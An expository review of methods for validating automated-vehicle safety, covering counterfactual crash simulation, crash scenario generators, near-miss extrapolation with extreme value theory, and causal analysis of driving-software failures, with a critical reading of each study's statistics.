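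Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, when the one in front brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The driver behind is looking away, starts to brake two seconds later at 7 m/s², and hits the stationary car at 10 m/s. An engineer then simulates the same crash with the driver replaced by software that starts to brake after half a second, and the car stops 15 metres short. With a delay of 1.6 seconds, it still crashes, but at 4 m/s. Counterfactual simulation can measure how much a system reduces the severity of crashes as well as how many it prevents.

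The method works best when the other road user would have behaved the same way whatever the automated car did. Wu and colleagues consider this mostly true of the front car in a rear-end crash, so they give that car a fixed speed profile. The assumption is less plausible when two cars merge, because each driver responds to the other. An automated car might also have approached more slowly and never reached the dangerous position.

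The choice of simulated driver also affects the estimated benefit of a safety system, as Bärgman, Boda and Dozza examined in a 2017 study. The earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite includes that study and a 2021 study in which Waymo researchers simulated how the company's software would have driven in reconstructed fatal crashes.

### A generator of rear-end crashes

A few hundred recorded crashes are too few to compare baseline and treatment precisely, so Wu and colleagues built a generator that produces more. No single source had all the data they needed.

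| Source | Rear-end crashes used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Investigation Sampling System (US), with speeds from the cars' own recorders | 408 | Only crashes after which a vehicle was towed |
| SHRP 2 (US), recordings from instrumented cars | 116, of which 37 have data on both cars | Hardly any severe crashes |
| GIDAS Pre-Crash Matrix (Germany), reconstructions by investigators | 861 | Only crashes with injuries |
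| The team's earlier study of the car in front, based on the two US sources | 132 | No data on the car behind |

Reconstructions also contain guesses. In 15% of the cases with data on both cars, the car behind starts at exactly 50 km/h, probably because investigators had no better evidence and assumed it was driving at the speed limit.

To compare crash severity across sources, the researchers used Delta-v, the total change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. Some recordings gave it only for the car behind, so they calculated the other car's Delta-v using the conservation of momentum. If a 2,000 kg car loses 3 m/s by hitting a 1,500 kg car, the lighter car gains 2,000/1,500 × 3 = 4 m/s. Where they did not know the masses, they drew the mass ratio from a distribution fitted to 748 other crashes.

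The next step corrected the bias towards severe crashes. The usual remedy is to sort crashes into bins and give more weight to under-represented bins. If minor crashes make up 60% of real crashes but 20% of the data, each one counts three times. This fails when a bin is empty, as some were here. Wu and colleagues instead drew many values from the target distribution and divided the weight of each among the recorded crashes closest to it. Crashes that were never among the closest got no weight, which left 324 of the 524 crashes with data on the car behind. The method fills gaps by giving more weight to the nearest recorded crashes, so it cannot restore kinds of crash that no source recorded.

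The researchers described each crash with twelve numbers, including the starting gap, both speeds and the braking of each car. They divided the crashes into six groups according to which car was faster at the start, whether either was stationary and whether the driver behind braked. They then fitted a separate distribution to each group, because a single smooth distribution would have blurred these differences. For example, both cars were stationary five seconds before impact in 16% of crashes.

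The simulated driver of the car behind combines three kinds of behaviour:

- In normal following, a standard traffic model sets the acceleration from the speed and the gap.
- As the car in front gets closer, its image on the driver's retina grows. The simulated driver accumulates this evidence and brakes when there is enough of it. A glance away from the road slows the accumulation, and the researchers draw how long the glance continues after the time to collision has fallen to five seconds.
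- In 9% of crashes, the driver pulls away from a standstill and accelerates into the car in front as if it were not there.

Wu and colleagues ran combinations of these values and kept the runs that ended in a crash about five seconds after the start, to match the length of the recordings. They stopped at 5,000 crashes and weighted them so that each of the twelve numbers had the right distribution.

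They then compared the Delta-v of the car in front in the generated crashes with the reference data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so the share of crashes below some Delta-v differed by 12 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), but the reference distribution rests on only 130 crashes. Even if all crashes had equal weight, a comparison of 5,000 crashes with 130 would detect only gaps of more than about 12 points. The researchers had also used the reference distribution to weight their data, so the result shows that the generator is consistent with its inputs. This is a weaker finding than agreement with crashes held back for a test.

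The clearest gain is in the range of severity, with generated crashes reaching a Delta-v of 13.8 m/s, compared with 7.4 m/s for the worst SHRP 2 crash. However, the generator produces too few crashes that start with both cars stationary and close together, which is its clearest failure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of limitation the generator was meant to overcome: its traffic model, which other researchers designed for normal following, does not let cars accelerate as aggressively as some real drivers do.

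### Carrying crash behaviour into new scenes

Wu and colleagues' approach requires a new driver model for each type of crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which covers many types by copying motion from recorded crashes into scenes of ordinary traffic. The scenes come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second recordings of city driving. The crash motion comes from trajectories that other researchers reconstructed from SHRP 2.

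Peng and colleagues object that existing generators reward a simulated car for causing a collision, so it accelerates into the other road user. Real drivers usually notice the danger and brake, though too late. Peng and colleagues divide a crash into four stages: intention formation, risk awareness, emergency response and collision. They use simple rules to mark where each stage begins in the recorded trajectories. Risk awareness begins when the time to collision or the distance falls below a threshold, or the closing speed rises above one. This label can be inaccurate, because a driver who is reading a phone enters the stage at the same moment as one who has seen the danger. Emergency response begins when the car brakes sharply.

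CrashSim creates a crash in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, receives an overhead view of the scene and a description of the traffic. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly endanger the car under test and proposes what that vehicle might do, such as changing lanes.
2. A search program looks through the recorded crashes for the closest match, first by type of interaction, then by individual crash, and finally by eight-second extract. If nothing is similar enough, CrashSim continues without a recorded example.
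3. The program converts six seconds of the recorded motion into twelve small steps, each with a distance and a change of heading. It applies these steps from the chosen vehicle's current position, so that the manoeuvre fits the new road.
4. A diffusion model trained on ordinary nuScenes driving generates paths for all the surrounding vehicles. During its last few steps of removing noise, the program pushes the chosen vehicle towards the recorded motion, the recorded timing of the stages and a collision. It also penalises leaving the road.

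The diffusion model generates plausible traffic, and the recorded crash adds behaviour that ordinary driving lacks. Emergency response takes up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when the researchers switch off the search for recorded crashes, so the search closes about half of the gap with real crashes. In crashes from two other generators, Strive and LD-scene, the attacking cars mostly keep accelerating and show little emergency response.

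Realistic individual crashes can still form an unrealistic collection, for instance if nearly all of them involve lane changes. Peng and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

*TV* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* is the real share of crash type *i* and *qᵢ* the simulated share. Suppose the real shares of three types are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the simulated shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The differences are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the distance is half of 20 points, or 0.1. One simulated crash in ten would have to change type for the shares to match. A distance of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means that the two sets have no type in common.

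Across five broad categories, CrashSim's distance from the real crash distribution is 0.093, smaller than either rival's. Without the vision-language model, the distance rises to 0.281. Much of this improvement comes from the researchers including the real share of each category in that model's instructions. The result therefore shows that CrashSim can follow a target distribution in scenes that may not suit that distribution, but not that it would arrive at the right one without being given it. Lane-change crashes are still too common because nuScenes contains many cars travelling side by side.

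The measure also depends on the categories. If every simulated rear-end crash happened at walking pace, the total variation distance would not change.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five planners on it. A planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path. On ordinary nuScenes scenes the planners performed almost equally well, with scores that differed by at most 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.58 on nuCrash. Planners that had learned from examples mainly had more severe collisions, while rule-based ones tended to swerve unstably or fail to complete the route. One learned planner often braked late or not at all when the car in front slowed down. The recommendation, which a language model generated from the results, was to train this planner on more such cases, but the researchers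 have not reported whether this helps.

A wide range makes nuCrash useful for comparing planners, though it does not establish that the planner that does best in nuCrash would be safest on the road. The researchers designed each scenario around the original car's recorded path and then replaced that car with the planner, so a planner that slows down early may never meet the intended danger. Peng and colleagues name traffic that reacts more to other vehicles as a goal for future work.

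### Searching the variations of a crash

Even a simple type of crash has more variations than engineers can conveniently run. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from 143 video-recorded crashes between two passenger cars in China. Rear-end crashes were the most common type. Zhou estimated the speeds from the distance each car covered between video frames and reconstructed the crashes in software. Four numbers describe a rear-end scenario: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and the deceleration of the car in front. Combining values taken at small steps across the recorded ranges gave 60,480 scenarios, in which Baidu's Apollo software drove the car behind.

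The search changes one of the four numbers at random and runs a nearby scenario that it has not yet tested. It moves to the new scenario if the cars came closer to colliding. To avoid getting stuck among similar dangerous scenarios, it sometimes accepts a safer one, with a probability that falls as the search goes on. In 11,000 tests, 23% of the scenarios ended in a crash, compared with 4.4% under random testing.

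Zhou reports that the search covered 96.8% of crash scenarios and random testing 25.1%. These are shares of the crash scenarios that at least one of the four methods compared found, so they exclude any that all four missed. As a rough check based on the random tests, if 4.4% of all 60,480 scenarios lead to a crash, there are about 2,640 crash scenarios. The search found about 2,530, so it probably found nearly all of them.

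The set itself is the weaker part. After Zhou removed outlying values, the hardest average braking by the car in front was 1.85 m/s², far gentler than an emergency stop. Zhou also combined the four numbers freely, which creates situations that may never have led to any of the recorded crashes. In one, the test car travels at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 metres behind a car travelling at 5.5 m/s. Even if the car in front did not brake at all, software that reacted in half a second would have to brake at about 7.6 m/s² to avoid hitting it. That is close to the limit of a dry road, so a crash there reveals little about Apollo.

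The 23% comes from a search for failures, and such searches don't measure accident rates. The 4.4% isn't an accident rate either, because random testing treats every combination as equally common.

### Screening synthetic crash records

Some researchers fit a generative model to a table of crash reports and use it to produce new rows, without simulating any motion. This is tempting when the outcome of interest is rare. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied injury severity in 1,477 American crashes involving automated vehicles. Nobody was hurt in 1,336 of them, 109 caused minor injuries and 32 caused moderate or worse injuries, including deaths.

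An invented row labelled "minor injury" may look more like a crash without injuries, in which case it teaches a prediction model the wrong boundary. Li and colleagues therefore screened the synthetic rows before using them. They trained three different models on real crashes only and used them as a committee. The best version of the screen preferred rows for which

- the committee gave the row's label a high probability,
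- that probability was well above the one for the next most likely label, and
- similar real crashes existed.

A fourth criterion, which required all the committee's models to choose the same label, made the results slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that it excludes useful borderline cases.

Screening raised balanced accuracy, the share of crashes classified correctly averaged across the three injury classes, from 35.8% to 37.7%. A model that always predicts "no injury" scores 33.3%, because it gets all of one class right and none of the other two. Each test set has about 33 minor-injury crashes, and with screening the model recognised roughly six of them instead of four. The researchers compared 16 versions of the screen on the same test data, which tends to inflate the best score, and the gain is smaller than the variation between repetitions. None of the model versions they highlight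 correctly identified any crash with moderate or worse injuries.

Screening can remove misleading rows, but it cannot add information missing from the records of the 32 severe crashes. A physical simulation has an advantage here because the laws of motion still apply at speeds the records do not cover.

### Failures that human crashes do not contain

The main objection to this approach is that people and software fail differently. Software does not look at a phone or fall asleep, and few human drivers would stop at a green light for cross traffic, as Autoware did. Replaying human crashes shows whether software avoids human mistakes, but it cannot reveal the new mistakes that software makes in situations where people drive safely.

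A study based only on recorded crashes can miss the new crashes that software would cause. Suppose software would prevent 80 of 100 recorded crashes. Over the same period, human drivers passed safely through a million similar encounters, and the software would crash in one of every 10,000 of them, causing 100 new crashes. The total would rise from 100 to 120, but the study would report an 80% reduction.

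One reply is to take the scenarios from crashes of automated vehicles. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous driving hazard scenario extraction and safety assessment based on crash reports*, collected 401 reports that companies had filed in California from 2019 to 2023. They kept the 197 that were complete enough and in which the vehicle was driving itself, and sorted them into standard crash types. The largest group, "lead vehicle stopped", had 87 crashes. The next largest, in which the vehicle behind was making a manoeuvre such as a turn, had 16.

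They also used a random forest to find which factors were most closely associated with injuries. The vehicles' movement before the crash ranked first, with 14.4% of the total importance, followed by the location and extent of the damage. But damage results from the crash, so it cannot help an engineer decide which conditions to simulate.

Gu and colleagues then recreated the two most common crash types in CARLA. In the first, a traffic light turns yellow and the automated car brakes at once, with a human-driven car following 15 or 20 metres behind. At 15 metres, the human driver could not avoid a collision above 16.5 m/s, and came within two metres of the automated car from 13.1 m/s. In the second, the automated car continues at a steady speed while the driver behind turns right.

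The reply succeeds only in part, because the automated car is in front in both scenarios and follows a script. The simulations therefore measure whether a human driver can avoid the automated car. They capture one real effect of automation, the rear-end crashes that abrupt braking can cause, but they hardly test the car's own decisions. The crash reports contribute to this problem, since the automated vehicle was stopped or parked before 54% of the crashes in the federal records that Li and colleagues studied.

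Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, focused on crashes in which both vehicles were moving. They started with 2,295 federal entries, discarded those with a censored description, and kept only cases where each vehicle was going straight, turning left or turning right, which left 235. An algorithm sorted these into 20 groups, and a language model wrote one test for each group. The model first adapted the description to what the simulator could reproduce, then chose the road layout, speeds and distances, and finally adjusted them to bring the vehicles closer together.

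Seventeen of the 20 tests matched the road type and movements of their group. One round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the 16 tests that had not already ended in a crash. In the tests, the simulated car often hit traffic cones in work zones, although it kept a safe distance from larger vehicles. Only nine of the 235 records involved a work zone, so random selection could easily have missed this problem.

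These faults are in a simple car-following program, not in the commercial software that was driving in the original crashes. The language model also invented details. Where a report contained nothing useful about the incident, the model generated a plausible crash to fit the category, and it replaced some crashes that the researchers considered irrelevant to their program. The resulting tests keep the setting of real automated-vehicle crashes but not necessarily the software error behind them. To look for that error, a developer would need the software version involved and a record of what its sensors detected, and the public reports contain neither.

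## The case for inferring accidents from simulated near misses

A simulator can supply the details that public crash reports lack, for near misses as well as crashes. *Simulating the Unseen*, a position paper by Li and colleagues, argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and that models should also learn from near misses. It offers a mathematical argument and a research agenda but no experiment.

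### Why crashes alone carry little information

The argument uses Fisher information, a measure of how well data can distinguish two nearby values of an unknown quantity. Li and colleagues treat each moment of driving as an independent trial with a small probability *p* of a crash.

1. One moment provides Fisher information of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is close to 1/*p* when *p* is small.
2. *N* moments provide *N* times as much, or about *N*/*p*.
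3. By a standard theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of *p* can have a variance below one divided by the total information, which is *p*/*N*.
4. The standard error is therefore at least √(*p*/*N*). Dividing it by *p* gives a relative error of at least 1/√(*Np*).

The relative error is the same as in plain simulation and depends on the expected number of crashes, *Np*. The paper puts *p* between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ per moment. If *p* is 10⁻⁹ and a moment lasts a tenth of a second, a relative error of 10% requires about 317 years of driving.

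Unrecorded causes make the data even less informative. Two drivers may follow the car ahead at the same speed and distance while one of them is reading a phone. Data that record only the cars' motion average the two drivers' risks together, so they predict crashes less well than data that also record attention.

Li and colleagues propose adding near misses to the data. They define a near miss as a moment without a crash in which the estimated crash probability exceeded some threshold. If near misses make up a share *α* of driving, the relative error falls to about 1/√(*N*(*p* + *α*)). For example, if 100 million moments contain 100 crashes and 10,000 near misses, the error falls from 10% to 1%.

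However, the smaller error applies to the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate, researchers must multiply the combined rate by the share of these events that are crashes. That share, 100 in 10,100, is uncertain by about 10% because it depends on the same 100 crashes. The gain disappears unless researchers know from another source how often a near miss turns into a crash. The definition has a related problem, because identifying near misses already requires a model of crash probability.

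The argument also relies on recorded near misses being more plentiful than they are. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) counts 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes in SHRP 2, a ratio of less than four to one. Even if each near-crash were as informative as a crash, including them would reduce the sampling error by only slightly more than half. A looser definition of a near-crash gives more events, but the additional ones are milder.

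Counterfactual simulation could supply both the extra events and the missing probability. Suppose researchers replay 1,000 near misses many times with different reaction times and levels of grip, and 2% of the replays end in a crash. The near misses then count as 20 crashes, with much less random error than a count of 20 observed crashes would have. But if the simulated drivers react too quickly and the true share is 4%, the estimate is half what it should be, and replaying more near misses does not correct it. Li and colleagues want generative models to produce such scenes, as CrashSim already does on a small scale. They suggest discarding some of the scenes until the crash counts match real records, so their method still needs real crash data.

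### Conflicts and time to collision

Researchers usually identify near misses from motion alone. A conflict is an encounter in which two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. For two cars in the same lane, the time to collision is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 15 metres behind one travelling at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Researchers keep the lowest value from each encounter.

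At junctions, where paths cross, time to collision must be calculated in two dimensions. The program treats each vehicle as a rectangle, finds the shortest distance between the two rectangles along their direction of relative motion, and divides it by the relative speed. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of 56 sources, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) report that one-dimensional values can be off by roughly 20% even in serious conflicts.

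The review gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for a serious conflict, but the danger at that threshold also depends on the closing speed. If the car in front holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid it is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. At 1.5 seconds, a closing speed of 10 m/s requires moderate braking of 3.3 m/s². A closing speed of 25 m/s requires 8.3 m/s², which is about the limit on a dry road. Two cars travelling a metre apart at the same speed have no defined time to collision, even though light braking by the front car could cause a crash. Li and colleagues point out that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and they trust the measure only as it approaches zero.

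### Extrapolating from conflicts to collisions

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data, such as a record flood. Applied to traffic, it uses the closest conflicts to estimate how often the time to collision would reach zero.

Researchers first put a minus sign in front of each time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and a collision is at zero. They choose a threshold *u*, for example −1.5 seconds, and measure how far each more dangerous conflict exceeds it. A conflict with a time to collision of 1.1 seconds exceeds it by 0.4 seconds. If the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the share of excesses no larger than *y* is

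*G*(*y*) = 1 − (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *σ* describes how spread out the excesses are, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly large ones become rare. If *ξ* is negative, no excess can be larger than *σ*/|*ξ*|; otherwise, there is no limit.

A collision requires an excess of |*u*|, so the probability that a conflict ends in a crash is

*R* = (1 + *ξ*|*u*|/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, *σ* is 0.3 and *ξ* is −0.1. Then *R* is (1 − 0.5)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A junction with ten such conflicts a day has 3,650 a year, which implies about 3.6 crashes a year, even if the data include none.

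### Five junctions in Leeds

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) applied this method to five four-arm junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the weekday hour from 8 to 9 a.m. five times at each junction with each of two models of driver behaviour, and matched the traffic volumes in both models to sensor counts.

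The rule-based model was Wiedemann, a standard car-following model, run in the simulator SUMO with its default settings. The company Inverted AI trained the learned model, Control-ITRA, on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries and optimised it for scenes of up to 20 seconds. The researchers therefore assembled each hour of traffic from 360 ten-second segments. Each simulated hour took about ten hours to compute. Control-ITRA's times to collision and speeds were closer to field data from signalled junctions than Wiedemann's were, although its cars did not go faster than 10 m/s.

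The researchers fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to each of the five runs separately and averaged the predictions. They also fitted it once to the pooled conflicts. They compared the predictions with police records of crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023, using 95% Poisson intervals for the recorded rates. The predictions in the table come from the learned model.

| Junction | Recorded crashes, 3 years | Crashes per year | 95% interval | Predicted, separate fits | Predicted, pooled fit | Simulated crashes, scaled to a year |
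|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | about 1 | about 1 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 8 | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 1 | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The predictions fell within the interval at all five junctions with separate fits, and at three with pooled conflicts. Conflicts from the Wiedemann model gave statistically invalid fits at four junctions and a prediction of zero at the fifth. Counting the learned model's own crashes did not give a rate within the interval at any junction.

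The figure of 47,304 crashes a year is scaled up from 27 crashes in five simulated hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so each simulated crash counts as 1,752 a year. Counting crashes over five hours could not have succeeded with any simulator. At 2.67 crashes a year, five hours would average 0.0015 crashes, so even a perfect simulator would almost always produce none, and zero lies outside every interval. The 27 crashes are still a sign of unrealistic driving, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of crashes in the training data.

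Those crashes also raise a doubt about the extrapolation. Extreme value theory should estimate the crash rate of the traffic that produced the conflicts, which here is the simulated traffic. At junction d, that traffic crashed at more than 10,000 times the rate either fit predicted. The predictions can be right about the real junction only if the simulated crashes are artifacts unrelated to the conflicts. The researchers assume something like this when they conclude that the model reproduces conflicts realistically but not crashes.

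### How demanding the comparison was

The five intervals are wide because the police recorded only 17 crashes. A constant guess of 1.2 crashes a year would also fall within all of them. Its average error is 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the separate fits, and its root mean square error, which penalises large misses more, is slightly lower, at 0.81 compared with 0.82. Although the constant was chosen with hindsight, its success shows that falling within the intervals is weak evidence of accuracy. Halving all five predictions would also leave each one within its interval. Unlike the constant, both fits rank junction d as the most dangerous, though a random ranking would do so one time in five.

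The difference between the two fits is more worrying. At junction b, the same five hours of traffic give an estimate of 1.79 crashes a year when fitted separately and 0.01 when pooled. The pooled curve has a maximum excess of about 1.43 seconds, and a collision requires 1.40, so the prediction depends on the last few hundredths of a second. At junction c, the pooled curve ends about 0.2 seconds before contact, so it gives a crash zero probability.

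Liu and colleagues also appear to have left the number of conflicts out of their calculation. The expected number of crashes is the probability of a crash per conflict multiplied by the number of conflicts (Tarko, 2022, *Estimating the Conflict-Crash Relationship*), but their printed formula multiplies the probability only by the number of observation periods in a year. Their pooled parameters for junction d give a crash probability of about 0.35% per conflict. Even one conflict in five hours would therefore imply about six crashes a year, and fitting a curve requires more than one conflict, yet they predict only 2.11 crashes. If they did omit the number of conflicts, the agreement with police records is largely a coincidence.

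Two other problems affect the comparison by amounts that are hard to quantify. Scaling the morning peak to all 8,760 hours of the year assumes rush-hour traffic day and night, which should make the predictions too high. Police crash counts are probably too low, since Li and colleagues estimate under-reporting of minor crashes at 30% to 40%. A larger sample of junctions would at least reduce the random error. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) also used morning-peak simulations when it compared conflicts with crash records, but it studied 83 junctions in British Columbia.

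The rule-based Wiedemann model had a harder task than in earlier studies, where researchers calibrated it to vehicle movements recorded at the junctions being studied. Liu and colleagues deliberately left it uncalibrated, because planners cannot record traffic at an unbuilt junction. A second rule-based model with default settings failed in the same way. The results therefore favour the learned model over uncalibrated rule-based models, but they do not show how it compares with calibrated ones. The published average errors do not help with this comparison, because Wiedemann's average of 0.67 comes from junction c alone, the only one with a valid fit.

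### The shape of the tail

Even a complete calculation depends on a part of the curve with little or no data. In the earlier example, changing only the shape parameter *ξ* has the following effect.

| Shape *ξ* | Conflicts closer than 0.5 s | Crash probability per conflict | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| 0 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.7% | 63 |

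With 100 conflicts, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.09, so the data could hardly distinguish adjacent rows. Yet crashes are impossible in the first row, while the third implies 25 a year. Simulating more traffic reduces this statistical error, but only a comparison with crashes can show whether the curve keeps the same shape up to contact. Li and colleagues object that extreme value theory relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

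Tarko found the same difficulty when fitting a Lomax distribution, which is a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape. Many pairs of parameters fitted the conflicts almost equally well but gave considerably different crash probabilities. Tarko's provisional solution is to fix one parameter and estimate the other. In simulated samples of 100 conflicts, the 90% intervals for the number of crashes included the true value for all 11 fixed values that Tarko tried. But the samples came from a Lomax distribution, so this does not show that real conflicts follow one. Tarko's simulations, modelled on young male drivers in SHRP 2, correspond to a shape of about +0.13, which implies a tail that never ends. The separate fits to the learned traffic in Leeds gave shapes from −0.53 to −0.04, which imply a tail with an endpoint.

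In at least one case, a comparison with real crashes has shown a large error in estimating crashes from near-crashes. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud's *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies* used data from the 100-car study, an American project that recorded about a year of everyday driving. Of the study's 384 rear-end near-crashes, 29 had radar data good enough to calculate the time to collision. A curve fitted to these times predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but 14 had happened. All but two of the crashes occurred in stop-start traffic, whereas the near-crashes occurred at higher speeds, so the researchers had extrapolated from one kind of event to another.

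This mismatch does not necessarily count against near misses. The 100-car study classed any contact with a measurable transfer of energy, at any speed, as a crash. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014), Jonasson and Rootzen conclude that the rear-end crashes in that study have little relevance for improving safety. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand. It found them useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but left extreme crashes to future research.

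Other tests have gone better. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, estimated rear-end collision rates from a field test of 250,000 km and found them reasonable compared with crash statistics. The results depend on how closeness is measured. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, found that extrapolating to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable works better than extrapolating to the collision itself. The brake threat number measures closeness to that point as the braking a car needs divided by the braking it has available. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash. In the two encounters at 1.5 seconds described earlier, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² has a brake threat number of 0.4 in the first and just over 1 in the second. Wu, Rahrovani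 and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, used this measure on field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures.

Åsljung's 2017 validation used human drivers so that crash statistics could serve as a reference. The distribution of conflicts may have a different kind of tail for driving software. Suppose a car brakes consistently enough to keep its time to collision at one second or more, but fails to detect a stationary lorry once in a million encounters. A curve fitted to its ordinary conflicts would describe how well it brakes for obstacles it has detected. The detection failure would not affect the curve until it occurred in the data, and by then it might already have caused a crash.

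## Whether a learned failure pathway is a cause

An engineer who wants to prevent accidents through a design change needs a causal rule, which identifies a condition that would make accidents rarer if it were changed. A model can predict accidents accurately using only predictive rules, which identify conditions under which accidents are more common. Insurers can use predictive rules, but these rules don't establish that changing a condition would prevent accidents.

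### A rule that blames the wrong condition

Suppose engineers simulate a car 40 times. In 20 runs there is fog and the brakes respond slowly, and in the other 20 the air is clear and the brakes work normally. Twelve runs in the first group end in a crash, and none in the second group do. In this simulator, the slow brakes cause every crash, and fog has no effect because the car relies on radar.

Suppose slow brakes cause the crashes in a set of simulated runs, and the brakes are slow in exactly the runs that have fog. A decision tree gains as much from splitting on fog as on the brakes, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the tree splits on fog, the brakes are the same in all the runs on each side, and splitting on them later gains nothing. The finished rule predicts crashes in fog. It would also score well on held-back runs, because fog and slow brakes coincide there too. If an engineer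 responds by fitting a better fog sensor, it will prevent no crashes. Thousands more runs of the same kind would not expose the mistake, but it would show up in twenty runs with fog and normal brakes and twenty with clear air and slow brakes.

The data must have some chance of containing every configuration whose effect the engineers want to estimate, a requirement that *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) calls positivity. The York method largely meets this requirement by combining deviations systematically, but runs drawn from realistic weather and traffic may not.

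Even a partial correlation can reverse a conclusion. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, give an illustrative example of a camera that sometimes misses objects. Bright scenes are common in sunshine, when the camera works well anyway. If *b* is brightness and *w* the weather, the miss rate among scenes that happen to have brightness *b* is

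*P*(miss | *b*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *b*) · *P*(miss | *b*, *w*).

If an engineer sets the brightness, the weather keeps its usual mix, and the rate becomes

*P*(miss | do(*b*)) = Σ *P*(*w*) · *P*(miss | *b*, *w*).

Their probabilities give the following results.

| Brightness | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

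In the example, high brightness has the lowest observed miss rate but the highest miss rate when an engineer imposes it. Software that brightens the images raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while software that shifts them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The second formula works only if engineers know that weather matters and have recorded it.

### Rerunning a case with one factor changed

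An accident record shows what happened once. A simulator can run the same case again with one factor changed, which tests a suspected cause directly. Counterfactual replays of recorded crashes use the same operation to estimate the benefit of a safety system. To look for a cause, an engineer would

1. replay the failure unchanged several times to see how often it recurs,
2. change one suspected factor and keep everything else the same, including the random seeds,
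3. check whether the run now ends in the same failure, a different one or none,
4. repeat both versions until chance cannot explain the difference, and
5. confirm that the changed situation could exist and that the system still met the original danger.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automated much of this. In one case, the driving system LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout. When the program removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove through. LAV's camera network had treated the truck as a possible red light and estimated the probability that braking was necessary at about 0.2, above the software's braking threshold of 0.1. The program then restored the truck and changed the software settings. Raising the braking threshold prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not.

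The researchers tried the method on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types whose causes earlier studies had confirmed. It found a responsible setting for ten types. The other two types, which covered seven accidents, came from missing features, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side. Apollo alone has 1,114 settings, so the program first compares the messages that the software modules exchange in the crash and in the safe replay. It then searches only the module where an important difference first appears. Without this step, the search found nothing in 12 hours. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that most modules run in every scenario, so a list of the code that ran would not narrow the search much.

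A change that prevents an accident may still be a bad repair. In another case, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and the program prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through a real red light that the network scored at 0.8. Feng and colleagues report that all the changed settings did better than the originals on 200 slightly altered versions of the accidents, but such versions are a poor test of how the car behaves elsewhere. They describe the program as a way to tune settings, and they leave the proper repair to people.

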